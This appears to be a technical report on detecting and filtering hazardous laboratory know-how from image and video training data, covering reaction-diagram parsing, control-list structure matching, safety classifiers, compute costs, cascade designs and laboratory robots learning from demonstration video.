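To read a reaction scheme, software has to work out which molecules are on which side of the arrow and which text belongs to which step. *RxnScribe* (2023) trained a model on 1,378 diagrams to identify each item and its role, but did not test whether the final reaction strings were right. The system in *Towards Large-scale Chemical Reaction Image Parsing via a Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) locates the starting materials, conditions and products, and also interprets the text of the conditions, passes the drawn molecules to a structure recogniser and assembles the reaction string.

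*RxnExBench* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test so far. It tested nine general multimodal models on 266 figures containing 3,565 reactions. Each figure has a general scheme with either a table of conditions or an array of related products, and readers often need the footnotes to complete a reaction. Trained chemists took about four to six hours on average to label each figure.

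GPT-5.5 did best, with an F1 score of 23.2% for identifying the starting materials, products and reagents. When solvent, temperature, time and other conditions also had to be right, no model scored above 8.9%. About three-quarters of the errors involved a wrong molecular structure. Supplying the correct structures for the drawn molecules raised the best scores to only 42.7% and 15.9%, so the models also had difficulty combining information from different parts of the figure.

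These scores probably understate what a filter could detect. Sun and colleagues counted a reaction as wrong if one molecule was wrong, whereas a filter might need to recognise only one listed molecule anywhere in the figure. The aspirin scheme is also much simpler than a table of 20 related reactions. But a developer who wants to remove only figures with complete instructions would need a filter that also reads the reaction conditions, on which the models score poorly.

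### Matching structures to control lists

Customs officers already have to match chemicals to control lists. *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (Stimson Center, 2023) describes a prototype by Stefano Costanzi's research group at American University. Because a chemical may have one name on a customs form and another on a control list, the tool compares structures. Its database covers eight lists, including those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

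The tool first converts a name, registry number or structure string into a structure. It standardises the structure so that variants of a chemical count as the same one. For example, the sodium salt of aspirin is written as `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)[O-].[Na+]`. Removing the sodium and restoring the missing hydrogen gives aspirin. The tool then searches its database for matching entries.

Some entries cover a family of compounds, defined by a fixed skeleton with variable parts. Aspirin's ring, for example, has four free positions. If each could hold hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine or a methyl group (one carbon with three hydrogens), the family would have 4⁴ = 256 members. A program can test whether a molecule belongs to the family without listing every member, by checking that it contains the aspirin skeleton and that the group at each free position is allowed. This matters because one entry in the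 Convention covers more than two million chemicals, including some that nobody has yet made, as *Expanding the Australia Group's chemical weapons precursors control list* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023) points out.

Family entries can also match despite some recognition errors. If software misread a chlorine on the aspirin ring as fluorine, the misread structure would still match the family entry, but not an entry for the chlorine compound alone.

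The prototype isn't ready to filter training data, because it cannot process queries in batches and has trouble converting some names and registry numbers. The conversion problem matters less for drawings, because structure recognition produces a string directly. Costanzi and colleagues suggest that a future version could include optical recognition.

#### Drawings of whole families

A single drawing can also represent a family of compounds. Chemists could draw the 256 aspirin variants as one ring with labels such as R¹ and R², and list the allowed groups beside it. These drawings, called Markush structures, are common in patents. PatCID identifies them but does not convert them to machine-readable structures, so a filter built on its output could not compare the compounds they cover with a control list.

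On three test sets, the specialised MarkushGlyph system of Andonian and colleagues converted between 52% and 61% of Markush structure drawings completely correctly, or up to 64% when it chose the most common of eight answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 15% and 41%, and Claude Opus 4.8 between 0% and 7%. On one set, a short description of the notation raised Claude's score to 26% under a more lenient measure, so part of its difficulty was with the notation. None of these scores covers the accompanying text that defines the allowed groups, which a filter would also need.

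Until conversion improves, a developer could send every family drawing to a more careful check instead of assuming that drawings that fail to convert are harmless. This would be expensive for patents, but probably less so for general web images, where such drawings should be rare.

### Medicines, pesticides and other false alarms

A broad definition of a chemical family covers compounds that nobody meant to include. Suppose a developer looked for aspirin by searching for its ring with an oxygen and an acid group on neighbouring corners. The search would also find salicylic acid and methyl salicylate, an ingredient of muscle rubs. A narrower definition would exclude them but might miss some aspirin variants.

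A structure search for listed chemical weapons and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) can also flag legitimate content, because some medicines and pesticides belong to the same broad chemical classes as listed compounds, and many precursors have legitimate uses. Costanzi and colleagues advise defining chemical families broadly enough to cover every chemical of concern, but not so broadly that they include low-risk ones. There seems to be no published count of the medicines or pesticides that such a search would wrongly flag, so a developer would have to measure this on its own data. Listed compounds are probably rare in that data, so even a low error rate could produce more wrong matches than correct ones.

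A correct match to a controlled compound doesn't make a page procedural. The structure of aspirin shows which atoms the molecule contains and how they connect, but not how to make it, purify it or press it into tablets. Pages about treaties, poison treatment or pollution may show controlled compounds without any instructions. *Lists of Chemical Warfare Agents and Precursors from International Nonproliferation Frameworks* (Costanzi, Slavick and colleagues, 2020) adds structures to the control lists to help prevent the spread of chemical weapons. A filter that removed every page with a match would remove much of this material.

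A developer could instead count a match as one listed term in a text filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built. Under their two-term rule, a page with a drawing of a listed compound and one relevant technical term would go to the classifier, which would check the page for instructions. A reaction scheme with a listed product could count for more than an isolated structure, since it shows at least part of a route. If an image isn't part of a page, the developer would need to judge the rest of the picture.

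Structure matching helps mainly with chemical weapons, because most biological procedures involve organisms and techniques that a molecular drawing would not identify, and nuclear and radiological hazards depend largely on materials and equipment.

### Can general models read these drawings?

A model probably learns less from a drawing it can't interpret, because it can't connect the structure with the surrounding text. The scores of general models therefore help a developer judge how urgent it is to filter such drawings.

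*Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) introduced MaCBench, which tests models on extracting information from papers, carrying out experiments and interpreting data. Later tests focus on how well models read structures and reactions. Scores are low but improving rapidly. On difficult journal drawings, GPT-4o got 7.9% right and GPT-5 got 19.7%. On reaction figures, GPT-4o scored 0.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 23.2%. The tests do not include the newest models, which may well do better.

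Low scores are only weak evidence that the drawings are harmless as training data. A model could recognise a molecule's main features, or learn from the conditions printed over an arrow, and still fail a test that requires every atom to be right. Training on many drawings paired with accurate text might also teach it to read drawings that lack such text. A developer who keeps an unfiltered collection may later use it to train a model that can interpret drawings earlier models could not.

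Removing a drawing achieves little if the same structure remains elsewhere as a SMILES string. For single molecules, checking the strings already in the text may matter more than filtering images. Reaction schemes are a stronger reason to filter images, because only the figure may show which conditions go with which molecules.

### Apparatus schematics

Most drawings of laboratory apparatus have no equivalent of SMILES. Engineers have standard symbols for pumps, valves and electrical parts, but these give little information about what the whole system is for. Export controls often define the equipment they cover by properties such as size and material, which a simple schematic may not show.

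A textbook drawing of apparatus for distilling lavender oil might show a heated flask, a cooled tube and a collecting vessel. The same arrangement can separate many other liquids. A filter that recognises these parts could therefore identify distillation, but not whether its purpose is harmful. The labels, caption, surrounding text or an unusual combination of parts may reveal that.

A developer could have a multimodal model describe the components, their connections and any labels, then give that description to the hazard classifier with the page text. The connections need particular attention because a description that only lists a flask, a tube and a vessel omits most of what a beginner could learn from the drawing, such as which end of the cooled tube is higher and where the water enters.

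There seem to be no published accuracy figures for reading apparatus drawings comparable with those for molecules. The developer could create a test from harmless schematics by having experts list the parts and connections in each, then measuring how many the model reports correctly. Pairs of nearly identical drawings, one with a misplaced connection, would show whether the model had examined the arrangement or only recognised a familiar type of apparatus.

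### Protocol flow diagrams

Flow diagrams contain more text than schematics, but a text filter may still miss them. A diagram of the school aspirin experiment might have boxes labelled "mix", "warm", "cool", "filter" and "dry", which are ordinary words that few keyword lists would include. After "cool", an arrow might lead to the question "Crystals?", with "yes" leading to "filter" and "no" to "scratch the glass", a common trick for starting crystals. Short written methods often leave out this kind of practical advice.

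Character recognition alone would extract the words without a reliable order. Software also has to identify the boxes and follow the arrows between them. It could then write the diagram as text: "Cool the mixture. If no crystals form, scratch the glass. When they form, filter." A text classifier could assess this version much more easily than a list of words. But if the software reversed an arrow or attached "yes" to the wrong branch, it could turn a working procedure into nonsense, and the classifier might not flag the diagram.

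Many flow diagrams have nothing to do with laboratory work, so a developer can't discard the whole category. Like apparatus schematics, they usually contain no string that a filter could look up, so the filter has to classify them by what they depict.

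## Classifying images and video by what they show, and the cost

An uncaptioned photograph of someone working at a bench contains no words, speech or molecular drawing for a filter to check, so the filter has to classify the scene itself. Classifiers that do this already exist, and several are free to download. They recognise nudity, bloodshed and guns fairly well. Nobody seems to have published one for hazardous laboratory procedures, so a developer has to judge how much of the existing technology could be reused and what it would cost to run.

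### What existing classifiers look for

Many older image filters recognised only one kind of content, such as nudity. Most newer ones are vision-language models, which receive a picture and a written policy and assess whether the picture breaks the policy. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained two such models on 4,571 examples. Both output a rating (safe or unsafe), a category and a short reason.

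Google's ShieldGemma team describes a similar model with four billion parameters in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025). It receives the picture, a policy and a question that it must answer with "Yes" or "No". The software then turns the log-likelihoods of the two answers, *L*(yes) and *L*(no), into a score:

*p* = (*e*^(*L*(yes)/*T*) + α) / (*e*^(*L*(yes)/*T*) + *e*^(*L*(no)/*T*) + 2α)

The constants *T* and α adjust how confident the scores are. With *T* = 1 and α = 0, *p* is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of both answers. Developers can choose the threshold for *p*, and a low threshold favours recall over precision.

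Two other widely available classifiers are mainly for checking what people send to chatbots and what the chatbots reply. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* documents a 12-billion-parameter model that developers can run themselves. OpenAI offers its moderation model as a free online service.

| Classifier | Harm categories for images | CBRN procedures | Published test on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (7B version) | Hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, crime, weapons or drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty, disasters | Not covered. The nearest rule concerns illegal weapons and making illegal drugs | 824 images: recall 91%, false positive rate about 10% |
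| ShieldGemma 2 | Sexual content, violence and gore, dangerous content | Not named. "Dangerous content" includes building firearms and explosives | About 500 images per category. For dangerous content: recall 92%, false positive rate about 9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Thirteen, from violent crime to election misinformation | Names all four kinds of weapon, but classifies conversations | Size not given. Single-image prompts: recall 41%, false positive rate 9% |
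| OpenAI moderation | Violence, self-harm, sexual content | Not covered. Instructions for wrongdoing are a text-only category | None |

The false positive rates for LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 are calculated from other published figures.

Llama Guard 4 has the closest listed category, which covers responses that help someone create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says the model is "not designed to perform image-only classification". It classifies a picture together with the English text of a conversation, and training images have no conversation attached. A developer could add a standard question to every picture, but Meta's results don't cover that use. The results also average all 13 categories, so the model's recall on weapons could be well above or below the overall 41%.

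OpenAI's moderation model returns a score of zero for instructions for wrongdoing when it receives only an image. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced plans to extend image support to more categories, but *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still lists image support for only the original three kinds of harm. OpenAI also used the Moderation API to filter GPT-4o's training data, but probably only the text, because it did not release the version that accepts images until September 2024, after it had trained GPT-4o.

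For video, *SafeWatch* (2024) reports a recall of 100% and a precision of 95.7% on firearms, one of the categories that the classifier had not seen in training. (The accuracy given beside them, 87.8%, is too low to be consistent with both, so it may measure something else.) These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to add a category by describing it in words, but a gun is a distinctive object that a single frame can show.

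Newer systems cover more kinds of input and more categories. *OmniGuard* (2025) and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) each present one classifier for text, images, video and audio. *GuardReasoner-Omni* also describes two models that sort images into 20 safety categories, and *ProGuard* (2025) uses 11 categories with 28 subcategories. *ProGuard* notes that risks differ between media, with deception mostly in text and sexual exposure mostly in images. A weapons category designed for text may therefore need a new definition for images that specifies which visible details would help someone carry out a procedure.

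### Accuracy on a different definition of harm

LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 each did best on their own makers' tests. On the LlavaGuard test, the larger LlavaGuard caught 91% of the unsafe images, compared with 56% for GPT-4o and 45% for OpenAI's moderation model. The comparison is unfair to the moderation model, which does not cover some of the test's categories for images.

Google's ShieldGemma team compared classifiers on 603 images from an outside collection, UnsafeBench, which the team had relabelled according to Google's policies. LlavaGuard flagged 73% of the images that Google considered not dangerous when it used its original policy, and 31% when it was given Google's policy. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 11%. LlavaGuard's rate on its own test was about 10%, so a developer can't assume that a published error rate will hold for a new definition of harm.

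Both models accept policies written by the user, so a developer could write one that describes hazardous laboratory work, but there is little evidence that this would work. Helff and colleagues tested whether LlavaGuard stops flagging a category when the policy permits it, which is easier than recognising a hazard that was never in its training data. The ShieldGemma team says its model can generalise to other policies but was fine-tuned only for three. The team also says the model's scope excludes harm that arises from an image and the text on it together, as it does in many labelled diagrams of procedures.

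The largest of these datasets with both images and video has 10,000 images and 1,000 videos. Yeh, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *T2Vs Meet VLMs*, collected half of each from the web and generated the other half. Half of the items are harmful, and they sorted these into ten categories, including violence, drugs and misinformation, but not weapons-relevant laboratory work. To avoid the expense of human labelling, they used three copies of GPT-4V to label each item, assigning one to argue that it was harmful, another to argue that it was harmless, and the third to decide.

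On a sample that people had also labelled, this method caught 87% of the harmful images and wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless ones. For video, it caught 76% and wrongly flagged 12%. The team had repeatedly changed the method's worked examples to improve its results on this sample, so the true error rates are probably higher. A classifier trained on such labels would learn some of their mistakes. The labels would contain more mistakes for laboratory hazards, unless the labelling model had expert-level knowledge.

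### Two training collections filtered by image

Most of these classifiers check material meant for people or chatbots, but developers have also used image classifiers to clean training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes filtering violent and sexual pictures out of hundreds of millions of captioned images before training an image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports similar filtering for the next version.

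For each category, OpenAI started with a few hundred positive and negative examples. It then improved the classifiers through active learning, in which software picks which images people label next. One method was to set a very low threshold for flagging images and have people label the flagged ones. Most of these were harmless, and training on them reduced false positives.

That method can't find harmful images that the classifier misses. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each with some of the labelled images held back, and noted which harmful ones they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar pictures and had people label them. This approach would also suit hazardous procedures, since a developer will have few examples to begin with, but it only finds pictures that resemble a known example.

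OpenAI set its filter thresholds to catch as much explicit and violent material as possible, even at the expense of removing harmless images, because it could train a model on more data later but would struggle to remove what the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. OpenAI also trained two smaller image generators, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and confirmed that the filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent material.

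As a side effect, the filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%, and the filtered model's pictures of a chief executive were almost all of men. OpenAI corrected much of this imbalance by giving more weight in training to the kinds of pictures the filter had depleted. A developer could use the same caption count to see whether a hazard filter removes too many pictures of subjects such as vaccine research or cheesemaking. Copying the correction would be riskier, because any hazardous pictures the filter had missed would probably resemble the removed ones and get extra weight too.

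In the other precedent, *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) filtered the 558,000 image-text pairs used to pretrain LLaVA, an open vision-language model. LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 images, and a language model, Command R+, reviewed LlavaGuard's written assessments and kept 7,111 of the flags. A separate classifier flagged 892 captions as toxic. The team removed the 7,531 distinct pairs covered by the remaining image flags and the caption flags, or 1.3% of the collection.

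Those totals imply that only 472 pairs had both a flagged picture and a flagged caption. The caption classifier therefore did not flag the captions of about 93% of the pictures that the image check flagged, close to the 94% implied by Birhane and colleagues' audit of LAION. Again, the two classifiers did not target exactly the same content.

Kanjula and colleagues left measuring how many of the removed pairs were actually toxic for future work. Unlike OpenAI, they also did not compare models trained with and without the removed pairs. In their second check, Command R+ worked from LlavaGuard's description, so if LlavaGuard had misread a picture, Command R+ could not detect the error. A hazard filter should avoid this weakness.

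### Why laboratory hazard is harder to see

As a harmless comparison, suppose a developer wants to remove instructions for making blue cheese but keep those for other cheeses. The vat, curd knife and moulds look much the same in both, and the cheesemaker's movements are similar. One difference is a pinch of powdered culture added to the milk at the start. Another comes much later, when the cheesemaker pierces the wheel with needles to let air in.

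Most frames of a video on making blue cheese would look the same as frames of a cheddar video, so a classifier that scores frames one at a time would find nothing in them to flag. Even the frame showing the powdered culture isn't enough, because cheddar needs a powdered culture too. The classifier would have to read the packet or connect the powder with the piercing of the cheese several minutes later. Laboratory footage poses the same difficulty, since harmless and harmful projects both use ordinary glassware and pipetting. A single picture of nudity or a gun, by contrast, contains most of the evidence a classifier needs.

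The frame rate determines whether the classifier receives the evidence at all. If software takes a frame every *s* seconds and an action lasts *d* seconds, the probability that at least one frame shows it is

*P* = *d*/*s*, or 1 if *d* is greater than *s*

Adding the powder might take four seconds. Yeh and colleagues represent each video by five frames, or one every four minutes in a 20-minute video, so the chance of catching this step would be under 2% (4/240). Sampling one frame every ten seconds would raise the chance to 40%, and sampling one a second would capture the step in about four frames. For longer videos, Yeh and colleagues took all five frames from the first 4,000, which last less than three minutes at 25 frames a second, so the piercing would never appear.

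Labelling is also harder. Almost anyone can label a picture of a gun, but only a cheesemaker is likely to recognise blue cheese from the early steps of making it. For hazardous laboratory work, the people who could label reliably are few and busy. Developers can't easily use generated images instead. The ShieldGemma team generated about 10,000 training images per policy, but generators often get laboratory procedures wrong, as Fu and colleagues found with video. If the images were accurate, the developer would be creating the kind of material it wanted to remove.

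### Is computing cost the obstacle?

The computation for a scan of a large collection is roughly

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens per image × number of images

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Scanning five billion images at 256 tokens each with a four-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 10²² operations. An Nvidia H100 processor can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. If the software achieves 40% of that, the scan takes about 7,200 H100-hours, or less than four days on the 80 H100s that O'Brien and colleagues used for their text filter.

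That estimate omits the image encoder, which can need more computation than the rest of the model. An encoder with 400 million parameters that processes 4,096 patches per image before condensing them into 256 tokens adds 3.3 trillion operations to the 2.0 trillion already counted. The table gives the estimate with and without the encoder.

| Material | Frames or images | H100-hours without encoder | H100-hours with encoder |
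|---|---|---|---|
| Five billion images | 5 billion | 7,200 | 18,700 |
| One million hours of video, one frame every 10 seconds | 360 million | 520 | 1,300 |
| One frame a second | 3.6 billion | 5,200 | 13,500 |
| Five frames a second | 18 billion | 26,000 | 67,000 |
| 30 frames a second | 108 billion | 155,000 | 404,000 |

At an assumed price of $3 per H100-hour, scanning the images would cost $22,000 to $56,000, and scanning the video at one frame a second would cost $16,000 to $40,000. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The image scan would add 0.1% to 0.3% to that total.

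Real software can be much slower. Helff and colleagues report that the smaller LlavaGuard, with half a billion parameters, takes 0.075 seconds per image on an A100, an older Nvidia processor. At that speed, five billion images would take about 104,000 A100-hours, far more than the formula gives for a model that small. One likely reason is that LlavaGuard generates a written explanation for each rating, token by token, while a filter needs only a score. Even so, at an assumed $2 per A100-hour, the scan would cost about $210,000, which a company training a large model can afford.

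The formula also leaves out the written policy, which adds tokens to every request unless the software processes it once and stores the result. For video, the formula assumes that the model examines frames separately or in short groups. At one frame a second, a 20-minute recording is 307,200 tokens. Processing them as one sequence takes considerably more computation, because the model compares each token with the others. Two-minute segments of 30,720 tokens avoid most of that extra computation, but the powder and the piercing could end up in different segments.

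#### Decoding, storage and experts

Video files store most frames as changes from other frames, so software often has to decode many frames to extract one. If a processor core decodes video at ten times playback speed, a million hours of video take 100,000 core-hours, or about four days on 1,000 cores. Sampling fewer frames reduces the model's computation much more than it reduces decoding.

At two megabits a second, a million hours of video take up about 900 terabytes, and five billion images of 100 kilobytes take up another 500. Storing both might cost around $28,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. But a developer who trains on them has to store and decode them anyway, so the filter adds little to storage and decoding costs as long as it runs on the same copy.

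Having experts check what the classifier flags would cost more than any of this. A 1% false positive rate on five billion images means about 50 million false alarms. At one minute per image and $100 an hour, reviewing them would take about 830,000 hours and cost $83 million.

Labels for training and testing the classifier are affordable by comparison. If two experts each spend two minutes on each of 5,000 pictures, the work takes about 330 hours and costs $33,000. Watching 1,000 ten-minute videos in full would take them another 330 hours. Finding hazardous examples would be harder, and the finished set would concentrate the material the developer is trying to keep out of circulation. It would need tight security, which would limit who could work on it and make outside checks harder.

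### One hazardous picture in 100,000

The 50 million false alarms come from the rarity of hazardous images. If π is the share of images that are hazardous, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the precision is

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

Suppose one image in 100,000 is hazardous, and the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. A dataset of five billion images would contain 50,000 hazardous ones. The classifier would flag 45,000 of them along with almost 50 million harmless images, so about one flagged image in 1,100 would be hazardous.

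Published test results can hide this problem. ShieldGemma 2's precision for dangerous content is 95.6%, but 67% of the images in that test break the policy. If one image in 100,000 were dangerous, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, about one flagged image in 9,000 would be dangerous.

Classifiers may have fewer false positives on ordinary pictures than on tests designed to be difficult. When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, it rated about 20,000 (1.5%) unsafe. Its false positive rate there can't have been much above 1.5%, compared with about 10% on its own test. In the example, though, the rate would have to fall to 0.0009% for half of the flagged images to be hazardous. Small tests can't show that a rate is anywhere near that low. LlavaGuard's has about 460 safe images, so even a perfect score would only show that the rate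 was probably below 0.65%.

Low precision rules out expert review of every flagged image, but a developer can remove all the flagged images automatically and lose only 1% of the collection. If laboratory pictures also make up 1% of the collection, however, the filter could remove every one of them. A developer should therefore measure the false positive rate on harmless laboratory pictures separately, and outsiders judging a filter should ask for that rate.

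### A cascade for images

A cascade can reduce the false alarms, because a larger model examines the doubtful cases with more context. The ShieldGemma team used a simple version to find training examples in WebLI, a collection of about ten billion images. A text classifier scored the captions of a random subset, and the team drew 120,000 images from those whose captions had more than a 10% probability of breaking a policy in at least one category. Filtering by caption finds relevant pictures quickly but misses those with harmless captions, so a hazard filter's first stage should also use the picture.

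A first stage could be a small classifier that works on CLIP vectors, which many developers have already computed. It only has to detect pictures that might show laboratory work or equipment, which is much easier than detecting a hazard. In the cheese example, it would look for cheesemaking of any kind. Next, the four-billion-parameter model would examine the picture with its caption. Finally, a 100-billion-parameter model would examine the picture with the text of its page, about 1,500 tokens in all.

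The rates in the table are invented for illustration, since nobody has published any for laboratory hazards. Each stage keeps 95% of the hazardous images that reach it. The first, second and third stages keep 2%, 5% and 10% of the harmless images that reach them. These rates rise because the images left at later stages are harder to classify.

| After | Hazardous images still flagged | Harmless images still flagged | Share hazardous | H100-hours |
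|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 50,000 | 5 billion | 0.001% | – |
| Small classifier on CLIP vectors | 47,500 | 100 million | 0.05% | Very few |
| Four-billion-parameter model | 45,100 | 5 million | 0.9% | 370 |
| 100-billion-parameter model | 42,900 | 500,000 | 8% | 1,060 |

The cascade catches about 2,100 fewer hazardous images than the single classifier in the previous example, but it also removes 49.5 million fewer harmless ones. Running the largest model on all five billion images would take about a million H100-hours. Each stage misses more than 2,000 hazardous images, which stay in the training data because later stages examine only what earlier stages flagged.

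Since computation is fairly cheap, the developer could drop the first stage and run the four-billion-parameter model on everything. If that model had a false positive rate of 1% across the whole collection, it would send 50 million harmless images to the largest model. Total computation would rise from about 1,400 H100-hours to 29,000, adding roughly $83,000 at $3 an hour. The filter could catch as many as 2,300 more hazardous images, but it would also remove about five million harmless ones instead of 500,000. This may be worthwhile for a developer worried about a few very revealing pictures.

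Letting certain images skip the early stages can also recover some of the losses. A picture from a methods journal, or a drawing that matches a controlled compound, could go straight to the largest model. Once someone confirms that a picture is hazardous, hash matching can also find copies that the first stage missed.

The last stage needs its own test before the developer relies on it to clear images. In Chen and colleagues' text experiment, adding a larger model as a second check made the filter worse. A visual cascade could fail in the same way if the largest model wrongly clears too many real photographs. Experts could check two random samples of 2,000 images, one from the 543,000 still flagged at the end and one from those the largest model cleared. Each sample would take about 33 hours. Reviewing all 543,000 flagged images would take about 9,000 hours, and the developer would probably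 do better to remove them, since they are only 0.01% of the collection.

### A cascade for video

The early stages can save computation on video by examining fewer frames. Sampling one frame a minute from a million hours of video gives 60 million frames, which the four-billion-parameter model could process in about 220 H100-hours. Sampling at this rate is enough to recognise a cheesemaking video, because the vat or the cheese is in view most of the time. It would work less well on a long recording in which someone makes cheese for only a few seconds, so the filter should also check the title and transcript.

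If 1% of the footage passed, the 100-billion-parameter model could examine those 10,000 hours in about 1,400 H100-hours at one frame a second, or about 6,900 at five frames a second. It would receive two-minute segments in order, with the speech from each. To connect the powder with the piercing, it would also need a short written record of earlier segments, which could miss a detail that seemed unimportant at the time. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the frames in which the cheesemaker adds something or changes tools, and giving them to the model again at the end.

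## Demonstration video as training data for laboratory robots

The filters described so far are meant to stop a model from passing practical know-how to a person. A robot can use a demonstration more directly. If its controller has learned from recordings how a hand tilts a jug, the robot can tilt one itself without anyone putting the skill into words. Footage of skilled hand movements could therefore be valuable for training a robot, even though it is of limited use to people without practice.

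### From a recording to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs the next short series of movements. Developers typically start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot recordings. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds its laboratory model on Qwen3-VL, a general model with about four billion parameters.

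Many robot recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot with a headset, game controller or keyboard. Software stores the camera images, joint positions and movements. A 20-second recording of the task "pour water into the blue cup", sampled 15 times a second, gives 300 examples, each pairing the data from one moment with the movement that came next.

Ren and colleagues trained their model in two stages. They first converted movements into tokens, which the model learned to predict much as it predicts words. They then added a second network that produces smooth movements by a method called flow matching. For a recorded movement *a* and a random starting value ε, the method computes a mixture and a target:

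*x* = τ*a* + (1 − τ)ε

*u* = *a* − ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network learns to predict *u* from *x*, τ, the joint positions and the first model's representation of the images and instruction. Suppose the operator moved the jug 4 units to the right and the random value is −2. At τ = 0.5, the mixture *x* is 1 and the target *u* is 6. To produce a movement, the software starts from a new random value and adds a tenth of the predicted change at each of ten steps. If that value is again −2 and the predictions are perfect, ten steps of 0.6 lead to 4.

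When a laboratory robot is trained on demonstration video, the text instruction only has to name the task. The robot learns the angle and speed of pouring from the recorded movements, so a text filter on the instructions can't assess that angle or speed.

### Learning from video of people

Teleoperation is slow because a person must operate a robot for an hour to produce each hour of data. Egocentric video, recorded by a camera on the worker's head or chest, is easier to collect. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) explains that the hands and the objects they hold often fill the centre of the picture, although they can hide each other and the camera moves with the body.

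Such video contains no robot commands, so developers estimate hand movements from the footage. *EgoStudy* (2026) describes human and robot movements by wrist motion and fingertip position, which lets one model learn from both.

More human video has so far led to better predictions. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of egocentric video and found a log-linear relationship between the amount of video and the model's error on recordings held back from training:

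*L* = *A* − *B* log₂ *H*

*L* is the error, *H* the number of hours, and *A* and *B* are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of *H* reduces the error by the same amount, *B*, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The error correlated strongly with performance on real robots. According to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), the Dyna-2 project has since extended training to a million hours and reported further gains.

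*HumanScale* (2026) reports that pretraining on first-person human video beat pretraining on real-robot data, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The experiment used a model that predicts future video along with movements, and the paper leaves a similar test of VLAs to future work. *IronMind* (2026), from the robotics team at the carmaker XPENG, lists some difficulties with human video: human hands differ from robot hands, software tracks them imprecisely, and written labels often match the action poorly.

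General video can help even without hand tracking or labels. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the model learned to predict a numerical representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones. To do this well, it has to learn how objects and hands usually move.

The team then froze this model and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of robot video, or about one hour for every 16,000 hours of internet video. The second model predicts how the scene will change if the robot makes a given movement. The system chooses movements whose predicted result resembles a photograph of the goal. Robot arms in two laboratories could pick up and place objects this way, although the team had collected no training data there. The robot video only had to teach the second model how the arm's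 movements change a scene, because the first model had already learned from internet video how scenes tend to change.

YouTube tutorials made up nearly a third of the clips sampled in the first stage. That stage used no captions or transcripts, so filtering that text would have changed the training only if the developer had also removed the matching videos. In other robot training, however, *EgoStudy* found that detailed captions improved the transfer from human video to robots, so developers have a reason to write descriptions that a filter can check.

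### Laboratory robots tested in 2026

Four systems published between May and October 2026 show how far laboratory robots have progressed. *LabVLA* was tested mostly in simulation. *ProtoAct* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) converted written cell-culture protocols into small robot tasks and trained two existing vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and π0, on some of them. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) used real robot arms whose hardware cost about $800 to $850, and collected 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each basic task. *BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-armed robot on the longest procedures.

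| System | Setting | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabVLA | Simulation | Six short tasks, such as pressing a button or pouring | 71.1% success on average, 70.0% with unfamiliar objects or layouts |
| LabVLA | Real robot arm | Four tasks, such as picking up, pouring and putting down | 74.0% to 86.5% average success, depending on clutter and object position |
| ProtoAct | Simulation | Five tasks, such as closing a centrifuge lid | 66% to 98% success with SmolVLA, 34% to 96% with π0 |
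| BioProVLA-Agent | Low-cost real robot arms | 12 one-armed tasks | 46.7% to 100% success |
| BioProVLA-Agent | Low-cost real robot arms | Three two-armed tasks, such as unscrewing a cap | 33.3% to 55.0% success |
| BioProVLA-Agent | Low-cost real robot arms | Six sequences of two or three tasks | 55.0% to 75.0% of steps completed |
| BioAgent | Real two-armed robot | Preparing a culture plate and loading an incubator, 20 steps | 66% complete success in 50 runs |
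| BioAgent | Real two-armed robot | Washing a culture plate, 31 steps | 58% complete success in 50 runs |

The results are not directly comparable, because the tasks, robots and definitions of success differ. The step figures for *BioProVLA-Agent* include partly finished sequences, while a BioAgent run succeeds only if every required result is correct. Liu and colleagues also ran three tasks on a real robot but did not report success rates for them.

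Robots often had trouble with liquids. LabVLA pressed buttons almost perfectly in simulation but succeeded at pouring only 43.3% of the time, and 34.2% in unfamiliar conditions. Ren and colleagues explain that the model receives no feedback on the liquid level.

Small error rates add up over a long procedure. BioAgent's individual skills succeeded 96.9% of the time on average. If steps failed independently, BioAgent would complete 53% of 20-step procedures (0.969²⁰) and 38% of 31-step procedures. Zhang and colleagues observed 54% and 40% with error recovery switched off, so individual skill failures could account for most of the failed runs.

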